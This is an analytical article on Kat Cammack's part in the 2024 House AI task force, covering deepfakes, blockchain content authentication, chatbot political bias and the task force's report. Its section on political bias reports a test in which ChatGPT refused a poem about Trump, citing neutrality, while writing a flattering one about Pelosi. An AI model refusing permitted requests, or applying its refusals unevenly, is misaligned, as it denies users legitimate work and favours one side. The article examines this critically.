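# Kat Cammack and the 2024 House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

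## The 2024 House task force and Cammack's seat on it

Kat Cammack is a Republican US representative from Florida. In 2024 she sat on the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats who spent ten months hearing from experts and then gave the leaders of both parties a report on what Congress should do about AI. The task force could recommend laws but had no power to advance bills.

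Cammack has served in the House since 3 January 2021, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *CAMMACK, Kat*. Her district covers north-central Florida, including Gainesville and the University of Florida, and she was previously deputy chief of staff to its last representative, Ted Yoho, according to the Associated Press' *AP Race Call* on her November 2024 win. *Kat Cammack wins reelection, AP projects* (Montalto, 2026) reported her most recent victory, on 3 November 2026.

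Standing committees do most of the House's detailed work on legislation, and much of the law on technology passes through the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Cammack joined it in January 2023. In the announcement from the Office of Kat Cammack, she listed internet access, the security of the electricity grid, the opioid crisis and "holding big tech accountable" as the committee business she cared about. During the task force's year she sat on two of its subcommittees, Communications and Technology, and Innovation, Data and Commerce, according to FedScoop's *Election integrity and 'digital liberty' are top of mind*, an interview with her. The first handles telecommunications and the internet, the second handled data privacy and consumer protection. She also belonged to the House's Rural Broadband and Blockchain caucuses, which are informal groups of members with a common interest. (A blockchain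 is a shared record, kept by many computers, whose past entries are very hard to alter.)

Her training is in international relations and defence studies, not computing, but she had some reputation for being good with technology. She joked to FedScoop that her office was "effectively House IT" because colleagues brought it their iPhones to reset. When the new Congress began in January 2025, she kept her seat on the communications subcommittee, moved to the one on commerce, manufacturing and trade, and joined the one on health, according to the Office of Kat Cammack's *Rep. Cammack Announces Her Energy & Commerce Committee Subcommittee Assignments* (2025).

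### Why the House created the task force

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Congress had talked about AI a good deal by then but passed little. The office of the task force's chair, Jay Obernolte, posted a news item that day titled *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). The Senate was ahead in that its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had run a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023 and was preparing a policy framework from them, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024).

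In the announcement (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024), Johnson argued that AI could transform the economy and society quickly enough that Congress had to plan for it across party lines. Jeffries agreed, but put more weight on sharing the benefits fairly and stopping "bad actors". Both leaders spoke of "guardrails" without naming any, and the task force was responsible for working out what they should be.

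The task force's formal charge was to produce a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, "developed in consultation with committees of jurisdiction", the standing committees with authority over particular subjects. A bill on bank lending goes to one committee, for example, and a bill on crop insurance to another. AI concerns nearly all of these committees. The task force could study AI as a whole and propose policy, but any bill it supported still had to pass through the ordinary committees.

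Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a graduate degree in AI and founded a video game company, chaired the group. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who calls himself a "recovering" computer science major, was co-chair. Both men said early on not to expect one big law. Lieu described "a multiyear process with different bills each year addressing different topics" to Axios (2024) nine days after the launch. But in September Obernolte said the members had just discussed 13 existing bills that they might endorse and that he thought could become law within the year, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology. The CREATE AI Act was at the top of his list. It would make permanent a pilot programme that gives researchers shared computing resources.

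Johnson and Jeffries each chose twelve members. According to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee and Members of the Bipartisan House Task Force* (2024), the 24 members came from twenty committees. Their political range was wide, with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York on one side and Darrell Issa of California on the other. Cammack, Neal Dunn, Scott Franklin and Laurel Lee, all Florida Republicans, made up a third of Johnson's picks. Cammack and Obernolte both sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee.

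### How it worked

The members first met in Johnson's office in March 2024. Obernolte described the meeting in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*. Some members raised deepfakes (images, video or audio made or altered by AI that pass as real) and their possible effects on elections. Others raised unfair bias, and the group discussed intellectual property at length. Obernolte wanted to sort these concerns into broad "pillars" and hold a hearing or two on each.

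He closed that first meeting to the public, and planned to close some later ones, so that members would feel able to ask questions that might show "a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". Other sessions would have witnesses and formal questioning, as usual.

Several of the task force's sessions were close to Cammack's interests, including those on deepfakes, federal preemption of state law, small business and energy. Members also held roundtables with well-known people who disagree sharply about AI, including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic; Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes most AI regulation; and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has campaigned for a pause in building the most powerful systems. By mid-September the task force was about to hold its 16th hearing. It held 25 hearings and roundtables in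 all, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025), and consulted over one hundred experts, according to Foushee's office.

Obernolte dropped the usual House hearing format, in which members speak in order of seniority and the parties alternate. Ocasio-Cortez told Bloomberg Government that the result was "a pretty collaborative environment", and Issa said that Obernolte did not push his own conclusions on colleagues. Both were praising a colleague in a friendly profile, which makes their accounts weaker evidence, but they belong to different parties. Cammack had a similar impression early in the process, telling Fox News that members were "pretty much on the same page" about AI's challenges and opportunities.

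Obernolte told the September audience that he and Lieu wanted a unanimous report, with approval from the speaker, the minority leader and "every single member of the task force". The task force did adopt the report unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. The report came out on 17 December 2024 and has 273 pages and fifteen chapters.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, suggested that the task force continue or become a formal select subcommittee, and Obernolte said on the day that its future was unclear. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, treat delivery of the report as the end of the task force's work. Cammack's role on it therefore ended in 2024, and anything she has said or done about AI since then has been as an ordinary member of the House.

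### Two questions about who regulates

At the first meeting the members also discussed what shape federal regulation might take. Obernolte gave Fox News two options: a new "broad-based licensing scheme", which he attributed to Europe, or more power for the "existing sectoral regulators". (The European Union's AI Act is a single law covering many fields, with heavier duties for riskier uses. "Licensing" is Obernolte's word for it.)

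The second option is sector-specific regulation, which leaves AI in each field to the agency that already regulates that field, instead of passing one AI law or founding one AI agency. The Food and Drug Administration, which already reviews medical devices, would oversee a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, and the banking regulators would oversee one that scores loan applications. This approach is attractive because the people checking the X-ray program know medicine. But each agency also needs staff who know AI, and some uses, such as a deepfake of a candidate, don't clearly belong to any one agency's field. Obernolte said the United States had been following the sectoral approach so far, and by September he was saying that the report would look at whether the agencies had the resources to continue.

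Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. For example, if a state requires a prominent label on every campaign advertisement made with AI, and Congress then passes a milder labelling rule that preempts state law, the state can no longer enforce its stricter rule.

Preemption can be full or partial, and Kudrin and her co-authors, two of them law students and the third a policy official at Google, list several forms that the report considers. Congress can set a uniform national rule, a floor that states may exceed, or a ceiling that they may not exceed, or it can stop states from acting for a fixed period. In the labelling example, a federal floor would leave the state's stricter rule in place, while a federal ceiling would override it. A politician who says only that they favour "a federal standard" therefore leaves open the most important question,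 which is whether states could keep stricter rules.

The two ideas are also independent. Someone can want existing agencies to handle AI and still want to let states add their own rules, or want a single federal AI agency and no state AI laws.

### What Cammack said on joining

Cammack's office put out a press release in the week of the launch, and the Alachua Chronicle, a local news site, printed it as *Congresswoman Kat Cammack appointed to new House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*. In her three-sentence statement, Cammack said that she was excited to join, that AI was changing society daily and Congress needed to know its "capabilities and dangers", and that she hoped to use common sense "to protect constitutional freedoms and national security without stifling innovation".

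Johnson's statement in the same release includes two of these three aims, protecting national security and encouraging innovation, along with keeping the country's competitive edge. A few weeks later he told Fox News that Congress should avoid regulation that "stifles innovation", nearly Cammack's phrase. On these two aims, her statement therefore shows little beyond agreement with the speaker who appointed her. Obernolte had also promised to "foster continued investment and innovation". This release alone is not enough evidence to treat worry about stifling innovation as a distinctive Cammack position.

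None of the four leaders quoted at the launch (Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu) mentioned the Constitution. They spoke of consumers, everyday Americans, and safe and trustworthy technology. Cammack put protecting constitutional freedoms first in her list, but did not explain which freedoms she meant or what threatened them. Her statement could refer to companies whose systems favour some opinions over others, a government that uses AI to watch people, or rules against deepfakes that also restrict lawful speech. Her interviews that year are clearer on this.

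A smaller difference is that Cammack's three-sentence statement doesn't use the word "guardrails", although the opening of her release repeats it from the joint announcement. Johnson spoke of considering what guardrails AI might need, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, asked for guardrails "to prioritize safety and fairness" in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Named to Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2024). The omission is weak evidence of Cammack's views, because press statements of this kind are short and often written by staff, and she did acknowledge that the technology had dangers.

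### What one member can take credit for

None of the report's fifteen chapters carries a member's name. Lieu singled out for thanks the "tremendous staff work" that went into running the task force and creating the report, in a release issued on the day of delivery, the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Cammack appears once in that release, in the list of members.

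Obernolte described the topics of the first closed meeting but did not name the speakers. He said "people" had worried about deepfakes and "people" had talked about bias. Cammack may well have been one of them, given what she was telling reporters that spring, but nothing in his account confirms it.

There is more evidence linking some other members to particular parts of the report. On the day it was released, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, issued a statement naming the priorities in it that she had championed: wider participation in AI research and education, civil rights and liberties, and AI's environmental and energy costs. Her office matched each to particular findings and recommendations. Bera had sent health care organisations his own request for information. At the time of the release, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, argued for a secure digital identity system, and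 Laurel Lee, another Florida Republican, talked about AI in cybersecurity. Even this evidence has limits, since politicians who claim to have championed a chapter are describing their own influence, and speaking about a topic is not the same as having shaped the text on it.

Overlap between Cammack's interests and the report's chapters is weak evidence of what she contributed. She sat on the Agriculture Committee and cared about deepfakes, and the report has chapters on agriculture and content authenticity. But the task force's 24 members came from twenty committees, so together they would have had an interest in nearly every subject, and a 2024 report on AI would have covered deepfakes without her.

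The unanimous vote is stronger evidence of Cammack's position. She accepted the report as a whole, including chapters that Democrats like Foushee were proud of, and it is fair to hold her to that. But this does not mean she endorsed every sentence. A text that needs 24 signatures will contain things that some signers wanted badly and others merely tolerated, and the vote doesn't show which ones Cammack wanted. Her priorities from that year have to come from her own words, chiefly the interviews she gave while the task force was meeting.

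## What Cammack said in interviews while the task force was at work

Cammack gave two interviews about AI in the task force's first weeks, one to FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, and one to Fox News Digital. The Fox interview was out by 27 March 2024, when Fox News (2024) listed it in an AI newsletter. The FedScoop interview has no date, but it comes just before a story about a deepfake-labeling bill introduced in the House on 21 March in *House AI task force*, FedScoop's running list of its stories.

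By then the members had met some AI leaders and held a few organisational meetings, but most of the 25 hearings and roundtables were still to come. The interviews therefore show the views Cammack brought to the task force, but not whether months of expert testimony changed them.

### Elections

Cammack told FedScoop that the 2024 election would be America's "first real up-close encounter with AI in a bad way". One such encounter had already happened in January, on the eve of New Hampshire's presidential primary, when voters received phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them to "save your vote" for the general election. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), this was the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter American voters. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

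Cammack gave the example of text messages falsely telling voters that a candidate was dropping out, an older trick that doesn't require AI. AI makes this kind of trick easier and lets the sender imitate a voice the voter knows.

Fox News published Cammack's comments alongside figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers got AI image tools to produce election disinformation in 41% of their attempts overall, and in 59% of their attempts at disinformation about voting itself. The figures are evidence of how weak the tools' safeguards were that spring, but they don't measure how many such images voters saw.

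Cammack wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to act before Congress. She said it should put together its "top concerns" and set guardrails wherever it had the authority, and Congress should then fill the gaps. She favored this order because agency officials can "react in real time". Some agencies overreact and others stand down, she said, but "This is not a situation where we want them to stand down."

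This position is slightly surprising because Cammack sponsors the REINS Act. According to her office, the act would stop major federal regulations from taking effect until Congress votes for them, and Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee later put it into their budget plans. A rule on campaign deepfakes would probably have been too small to count as major, so the two positions are compatible. Still, she generally wants Congress to control agencies closely, and here she was asking an agency to act first, which suggests that she took the threat to the election seriously.

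Elkind (2024) reported on 4 March, in *House AI task force chair signals push for legislative measures as election*, that Obernolte hoped Congress would start "creating and passing some legislation" that year, because some AI problems were pressing while others could wait.

The FEC also had limited reach. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had petitioned the Commission for a deepfake rule, thought it had authority over candidates "but not political committees or others". He said in NewsNation's *How AI is changing the 2024 election* that a rule would be good, "but it's not enough". For example, the person who admitted commissioning the New Hampshire calls was a political operative, not a candidate.

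The FEC had said that it would settle the matter by early summer, but it took until September 2024 and then declined to write a new rule. The commissioners instead issued an interpretation of the existing law, which bars candidates from fraudulently posing as speaking for an opponent. They said that this law applies whatever technology the candidate uses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) acted much faster. In February, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls, it ruled that the existing law on robocalls covers cloned voices. Cammack therefore had a point about agencies being able to react in real time, but she named the FEC rather than the FCC, which her own communications subcommittee oversees. Congress passed no law on election deepfakes before the vote.

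Americans did meet AI "in a bad way" in 2024, as Cammack had forecast, but the evidence doesn't show that it did the kind of damage she feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made something equally misleading to the rest without AI and at little cost. Their sample contains only deepfakes that became public, so it would miss any that circulated only in private messages. Their findings do fit the view of Mike Nellis, a Democratic strategist, who told NewsNation before the vote that campaigns are often slow to adopt new technology and that 2026 would be "the real AI election".

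### Deepfakes and the blockchain proposal

A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that shows where content came from, such as a faint pattern that an image generator adds to its pictures and software can later detect. Cammack told Fox News that watermarking was "just a Band-Aid", because AI can remove the mark. She wanted a "root solution", and said that she and her team were working on a framework that would use blockchain to authenticate content. She thought it would be especially useful for candidates and legislators, who could have all their photos and videos authenticated.

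Watermarking AI content labels the fakes, so it depends on the cooperation of forgers, who have good reason to remove the mark, or at least of the companies whose tools they use. The best argument for Cammack's approach of labeling genuine material is that it depends on people who want the public to believe them, such as congressional offices, and they have good reason to add a mark.

The strategy wasn't partisan. Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's technology policy director, had already argued that Americans must be able to tell whether images and videos from the government are authentic, according to Sternlicht (2023), in *White House tech policy director says every U.S. citizen must have the*. There are also several ways to carry it out. Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* lists blockchain with hashing and content provenance among methods that record where a piece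 of media came from. (Provenance means the recorded origin and editing history of the content.)

Cammack didn't give Fox the technical details, but blockchain authentication usually works roughly like this. Suppose her office wants to publish a video of a speech.

1. **Fingerprint the file.** The office runs the video through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string is 256 bits long, so there are about 10^77 possible fingerprints. Changing a single frame produces a completely different one.
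2. **Sign the fingerprint.** The office holds a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to compute a digital signature on the fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't feasibly forge one.
3. **Record it.** The office puts the fingerprint and signature on a blockchain, which adds the time. The video itself can stay elsewhere.
4. **Compare later.** A journalist who receives a copy computes its fingerprint and looks for it on the blockchain. If it's there with a valid signature, the journalist has exactly the file that the office registered.

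The signature by itself shows that the holder of the key approved the file, and the office could publish its signatures on its website. The blockchain adds a public date that nobody, including the office, can quietly change, and a record that survives if the website goes down. That is useful if people later argue about which version of a video came first, but less useful for deciding whether a clip is real. The main industry standard for provenance, which Adobe and Microsoft helped to found, attaches signed records to files without a blockchain.

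The scheme also has limits that no choice of database would fix. A missing record proves very little, because nearly all genuine recordings would be unregistered. If a voter films a candidate saying something embarrassing, the candidate's office won't sign the video, and could even cite the missing signature as a reason to doubt it. A match shows who registered a file and when, but not that the contents are true, since an office can sign a misleadingly edited video as easily as an honest one.

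Ordinary copying is also a problem because social media sites compress uploaded videos, which changes the file and therefore its fingerprint, even though the video looks the same. Developers can use "perceptual" fingerprints that tolerate small changes, but then a small malicious edit may also go undetected.

If Biden's staff had registered every real recording of his voice under the scheme, the New Hampshire calls would still have gone out. A voter picking up the phone would have had no file to check and no reason to think of checking. Registration might have helped reporters debunk the calls a little faster, but they could also phone the White House.

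In the content authenticity chapter of its December report, the task force agreed with Cammack that people can remove watermarks, but didn't adopt her idea of a root solution. It concluded that no single technique is best, and warned that a verified history doesn't make content true. According to MeriTalk, the members also thought that teaching the public about the technology would help but wouldn't be enough. They favoured a mix of methods matched to the risk.

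One method they suggested was digital identity technology, which lets people prove who they are online. Cammack's scheme would need something similar, because a signature shows only that someone held a particular key. A journalist also has to know that the key belongs to Cammack's office and not to an impostor who registered under her name.

Cammack voted for this more cautious conclusion nine months after the Fox interview. She could still have wanted blockchain as one tool among several, but the vote is hard to reconcile with calling it the root solution. She doesn't appear to have published the framework she described. Her later blockchain work has been broader. In March 2025 she introduced a bipartisan bill with Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, according to The Floridian's *Cammack Announces Launching of Task Force to Harness Emerging Modern Tech*. The House passed the Deploying American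 Blockchains Act that year, and her office presented it as a way to make the United States a leader in the technology generally.

### Political bias in language models

In her statement on joining the task force, Cammack promised to protect constitutional freedoms but did not name a threat to them. In the FedScoop interview, she named language models that favour one side of politics as a threat. A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Cammack wanted Congress to approach AI first as a "philosophical product", meaning that developers should build models on basic values, including equal opportunity, liberty, diversity of thought and constitutional protections. She described the choice as "digital liberty versus digital authoritarianism".

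Without those values, she said, the result would be what already existed, a system that "will write a poem about Nancy Pelosi but not Donald Trump". She had tested this herself in May 2023. ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Trump, saying it had to remain neutral, but then wrote one calling Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker, "a woman of power and grace". *Congress is nervous about ChatGPT influencing elections* (Goba, 2023) reports that Cammack raised this with Sam Altman at an informal briefing for a few dozen members of Congress. By Cammack's account, Altman called it "embarrassing and concerning".

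The test shows an inconsistency, since a program that cites neutrality when it refuses to write about one politician should refuse for the other as well. But it's a single pair of requests, and language models often answer the same request differently on different tries. Trump and Pelosi also differ in more than party, so a better test would use many pairs of comparable politicians and repeat each request. The poem was also about ten months old when Cammack described it to FedScoop as an example of what "we currently have today", and OpenAI updates the product frequently.

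A slant can enter a model through its training text, through the people who rate its answers during later training, or through a company's rules about what to refuse. The poem looks most like the result of a refusal rule, which a company can change fairly easily. A slant absorbed from millions of documents is much harder to find and remove. Cammack's talk of a "philosophical" foundation fits that kind of slant better than it fits the poem.

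Her general complaint has better evidence behind it than the poem. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of the models, though Democrats saw less of it than Republicans did. They saw less slant when the researchers instructed models to be neutral. The study measures perception, and an answer that seems slanted to many people can still be accurate. But because Democrats also saw the slant, the complaint is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance.

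In October 2025, OpenAI published its own test, which used about 500 questions ranging from neutral to heavily loaded. Its models stayed close to objective on the neutral questions and did worse on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions skewed the answers more than conservative ones did. OpenAI was grading its own product against its own definition of bias, but the result is at least unflattering to the company.

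So Cammack was probably right that there was a slant. Her remedy is less clear, because she asked for several things that can conflict. Her complaint about the poem suggests that models should treat both parties alike. But she also told FedScoop that users should expect "a truthful" outcome rather than an equal one, and on some factual questions a truthful answer will favor one party. Her list of values includes liberty and equal opportunity, which nearly everyone in American politics supports in the abstract. They disagree about what these mean for gun laws or university admissions, so a developer who built in one interpretation would be taking a side.

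The task force's chapter on civil rights and liberties deals with bias in AI systems used to make consequential decisions about people. The members wanted humans to check such systems for flaws, agencies to guard against discrimination, regulators to have the necessary expertise, and better technical standards to reduce errors. None of the chapter's recommendations covers the political leanings of chatbots.

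The two problems need different tests. An auditor can test a lending program for discrimination by comparing how it treats applicants who differ only in race, and by checking its predictions against who repaid. The auditor has no similar record for checking a poem about Pelosi. Cammack told Fox News that she hoped to make sure "we're weeding out bias", and in the next sentence she explained this as not pushing answers "to fit a political agenda". It would therefore be a mistake to treat her remark as early support for the civil rights chapter, even though both use the word "bias".

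### Overregulation and smaller firms

Cammack told Fox News, "The worst thing government can do is stamp out innovation through overregulation", and told FedScoop that she worried about Washington coming in with "a heavy hand". She had made the same general point in her statement on joining the task force.

She was more specific about smaller firms, telling Fox that she would focus on protecting access to the market for "some of the smaller players", as the outlet put it, and on ensuring that there was no bias. The usual argument for protecting smaller firms is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. If every developer must pay for the same audit, OpenAI can easily afford it but a company of ten people may go out of business, so a rule aimed at the largest companies can end up protecting them from competition. OpenAI's Altman told senators in May 2023 that "some regulation would be quite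 wise" on AI and elections, according to Goba. The task force also discussed the position of smaller companies in its report's chapter on small business.

Cammack's wish for light regulation is in tension with her wish for Congress to care about what models answer. She told FedScoop, in consecutive sentences, that she feared overregulation would stamp out innovation and that she feared "real implications" if nobody addressed the philosophical issue in language models. A law requiring politically balanced answers would be heavy regulation, because an official would have to decide what counts as balanced and small firms would have to pay to prove that they complied. It would also give the government influence over what people read, which is closer to "digital authoritarianism" than to liberty.

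In Cammack's defense, she never asked for such a law. In the FedScoop interview, she asked that companies share with Congress what they're developing and what they expect from it, so that government could say to them, "tell us what you know so we can be better." Members of Congress can press a company in public without passing a law, as she did with Altman. Protecting small firms also serves both of her aims. If many companies offer models, a user who dislikes the slant of one can switch to another, and no official has to judge which is neutral.

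This reply is fairly strong, but it depends on competition that may not develop. The most capable models are very expensive to build, and smaller companies often build their products on a large company's model and so inherit some of its slant. Cammack also spoke of dealing with language models "on the front end", before problems appear, whereas competition usually works after customers have noticed something they don't like. She didn't tell either outlet what Congress should do if companies heard the complaint and didn't change their models.

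## How the final report argued for regulation by sector and for innovation

Cammack told reporters in the spring of 2024 that she feared overregulation, but she said little about what form AI regulation should take. In its final report that December, the task force attributed American leadership in AI to a thriving innovation ecosystem and flexible regulation by sector, and concluded that the country should keep both.

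When the report came out, Obernolte said that AI was "already largely regulated" in the United States and that Americans who feared otherwise were mistaken, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). He meant that most laws govern what people and companies do, whatever tools they use. He wanted Congress to concentrate on "regulating outcomes", which would also spare it from having to define AI, a problem the report covers in a separate appendix.

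The historical part of this argument is fairly weak. The United States led in AI while it regulated by sector, but it also had deep capital markets, strong universities and $2.9 billion in government funding for AI research in 2023. Kudrin and colleagues note that the task force also found China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and citations. "Leadership" here therefore has to mean something else, such as having the best companies and models. The practical case for sector regulators is better and doesn't depend on this history.

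Published accounts disagree about how many recommendations the task force made because the report is inconsistent. It gives 66 key findings throughout, but the cover letter gives 85 recommendations and the introduction gives 89. The overview lists 85, so that is the safer figure. Kudrin and colleagues use 85, while Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, quote 89.

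### The seven principles and the novelty test

The task force set out seven principles for Congress. Four are aims that almost any member could support: promote AI innovation, protect people against AI's risks and harms, equip the government to use AI, and keep humans at the center of AI policy. These aims can conflict, for example when a safeguard slows down a useful product. The other three principles are to check whether an AI issue is new, to prefer sector regulators, and to take an incremental approach. These matter more in practice because lawmakers can use them to decide how to proceed.

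Under the novelty test, a lawmaker first asks whether a problem with AI is new, an old problem that AI has changed, or an old problem that AI has left largely unchanged. The test is meant to avoid duplicating laws that already work. New problems come from "capabilities that did not previously exist" and are the most likely to need new laws.

Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI program to rank job applicants. The program learned from ten years of decisions by managers who preferred men, and it ranks women lower.

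Sex discrimination in hiring is an old problem, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already forbids it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law, and an employer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. A new law against "AI discrimination in hiring" would mostly repeat Title VII.

But AI has made the discrimination harder to detect and spread it further. A rejected applicant may not know that a program ranked her. The company bought the program from a vendor, so it may not know why she ranked low. If 200 employers buy the same program, she will face the same flaw at each of them.

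Nothing in the case is obviously new as the task force uses the word, so the test suggests leaving the ban alone, making sure the Commission has staff who can examine such programs, and considering a narrow rule on disclosure or testing. The civil rights chapter contains similar recommendations, including transparency toward the people a system affects.

Civil rights groups thought the task force had not gone far enough. Alex Ault of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law complained that people are "kept in the dark" about when AI tools make decisions about their lives, and his group wanted Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular testing and a ban on biased AI. By contrast, Reason Foundation's *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation* praised the task force for relying on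 existing consumer protection, civil rights and safety statutes.

In the hiring example, Reason is right that the ban exists, and the civil rights groups are right that it does little for an applicant who can't discover the violation. The novelty test separates the easy part of the problem from the hard part, but it doesn't settle their dispute. For problems that AI has changed, the test only requires Congress to check whether the existing law still works, and people's conclusions will tend to follow the views they already hold on regulation.

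### Existing agencies and small steps

The report's two key philosophies are regulation by sector and incremental lawmaking, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024).

The main argument for sector regulators is that the danger of an AI system depends on its use. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommendation program could kill people in one that sets drug doses, so regulators need to know the field. The agencies also already have legal powers, so they can act without waiting for Congress. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, told Tech Policy Press that this approach would make oversight "practical and precise". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed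 the report's close match with the Chamber's own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach".

The task force found that 80 percent of federal IT spending goes to maintaining outdated systems and that agencies need to hire more AI experts, which gives some reason to doubt that they are ready to regulate AI. It recommended new hiring methods and asked that sector regulators have enough money and knowledge to deal with AI in their fields. If Congress keeps the sectoral framework without funding these measures, the result will be closer to no regulation than to what the task force described.

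Lieu had described the same incremental approach soon after the launch, with a series of limited laws instead of one big one. He gave the main reason in a statement issued through the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, saying that because the technology was changing so quickly, "we don't know what we don't know". A detailed law can become outdated within a year or two, and Congress finds it hard to revise laws it has passed.

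The intellectual property chapter is an example of this caution. AI companies train their models on books, articles and images that other people own, and the owners have sued. The task force did not recommend legislation on this because so many of the cases were still pending. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty called this conclusion "exactly wrong", arguing that an industry built on other people's work would establish itself while the courts deliberated.

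Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, made a similar objection to the whole approach, arguing that Congress waited to act on social media more than 20 years ago and users are now living with the harms. Waiting is sensible when Congress can still fix the problem later without too much difficulty, but it makes less sense when an industry develops around the practice or nobody follows up. In the same set of reactions, Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden, said that Congress "has mostly failed to act on AI governance".

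### Preemption

The eight-page chapter on preemption shows how far the members could agree. They listed benefits and drawbacks of overriding state AI laws. A single national rule is simpler for companies that operate in every state, while state laws can suit local conditions and let the country try several approaches at once. The chapter's only recommendation was that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in different sectors.

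Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, liked most of the report but said that it "completely punts" on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. He worried that a patchwork of laws like Colorado's could make the rest of the report irrelevant. The Colorado law, passed in May 2024, gave companies new duties to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. It covered hiring, so preemption could determine whether job applicants there had more protection than Title VII gives them.

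Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could add to, took the opposite lesson from the chapter. Castro, who shares Thierer's dislike of the patchwork of state laws, thought the chapter highlighted the benefits of a unified national framework. People with such different aims could all use the chapter to support their views, which suggests that Thierer was right that it put off a decision.

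The Chamber of Commerce looked forward to working with the task force on its recommendations, "including the implementation of a preemptive national privacy law". But according to Kudrin and colleagues, the privacy chapter's two recommendations were to promote access to data in ways that protect privacy, and to pursue privacy legislation that is "generally applicable and technology-neutral". Neither included having federal law override state laws.

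Preemption also weakens Obernolte's hope that Congress can avoid defining AI. Congress can ban a harmful outcome without defining AI, because the ban applies whatever caused the harm, but if it overrides state "AI laws", courts need a definition to know which laws that covers. If the definition includes any software that scores people, the federal law could override state rules on credit reports that are much older than modern AI.

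### Small firms

The members found that small businesses are eager to adopt AI but often lack the knowledge to do so. They also found that small AI developers struggle to compete with large ones because of high startup costs, and that complying with federal rules is a heavier burden for small firms. They recommended supporting AI training, investigating the firms' shortage of resources, and easing compliance burdens.

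Lighter burdens for small companies have plenty of precedent. Title VII, for instance, doesn't apply to employers with fewer than 15 workers. But a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its AI can do, because a ten-person firm can sell a flawed hiring program to hundreds of employers. An exemption based on the number of people a product affects would address this better than one based on staff numbers.

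It's also doubtful that compliance was the main obstacle for small developers in 2024, when Congress had passed very little law specific to AI. The members' own finding about startup costs suggests that the price of computing power, data and skilled staff was a bigger one. Radsch was surprised that the task force left competition policy to an appendix on areas for future exploration, given how few companies dominate these markets. The task force may have included easing paperwork because Democrats and Republicans can agree on it more readily than on antitrust action.

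### Open models

The chapter on open and closed systems challenged the members' preference for innovation more than any other. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine its behavior. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let people use the models through a website or a paid connection, while developers of open models publish the weights so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the models.

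Open models help researchers and offset some of small firms' costs. They also help criminals and rival governments, and people have used them to make sexual images of children. The task force found limited evidence for restricting open models at that time but left room for later restrictions. It also asked for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might pose to be evaluated.

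Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, praised the report for supporting open source and for prioritizing demonstrable harms over speculative ones. The ACLU shares few of his other views on the report, but it also approved of addressing "real – not speculative – harms", partly because broad rules on AI content can restrict lawful speech.

This standard works well for harms that appear gradually and that regulators can stop. But a developer can't recall published weights. If a company discovers that its closed model helps people make a nerve agent, it can block those requests the same day, whereas the publisher of an open model can only ask people to stop using their copies. By the time such a harm can be demonstrated, the incremental approach has lost its main advantage, the chance to correct mistakes. The obvious answer is to evaluate models before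 release. The task force's request for evaluation is a step toward that, but a request to study a threat is much weaker than a rule that a dangerous model must stay closed.

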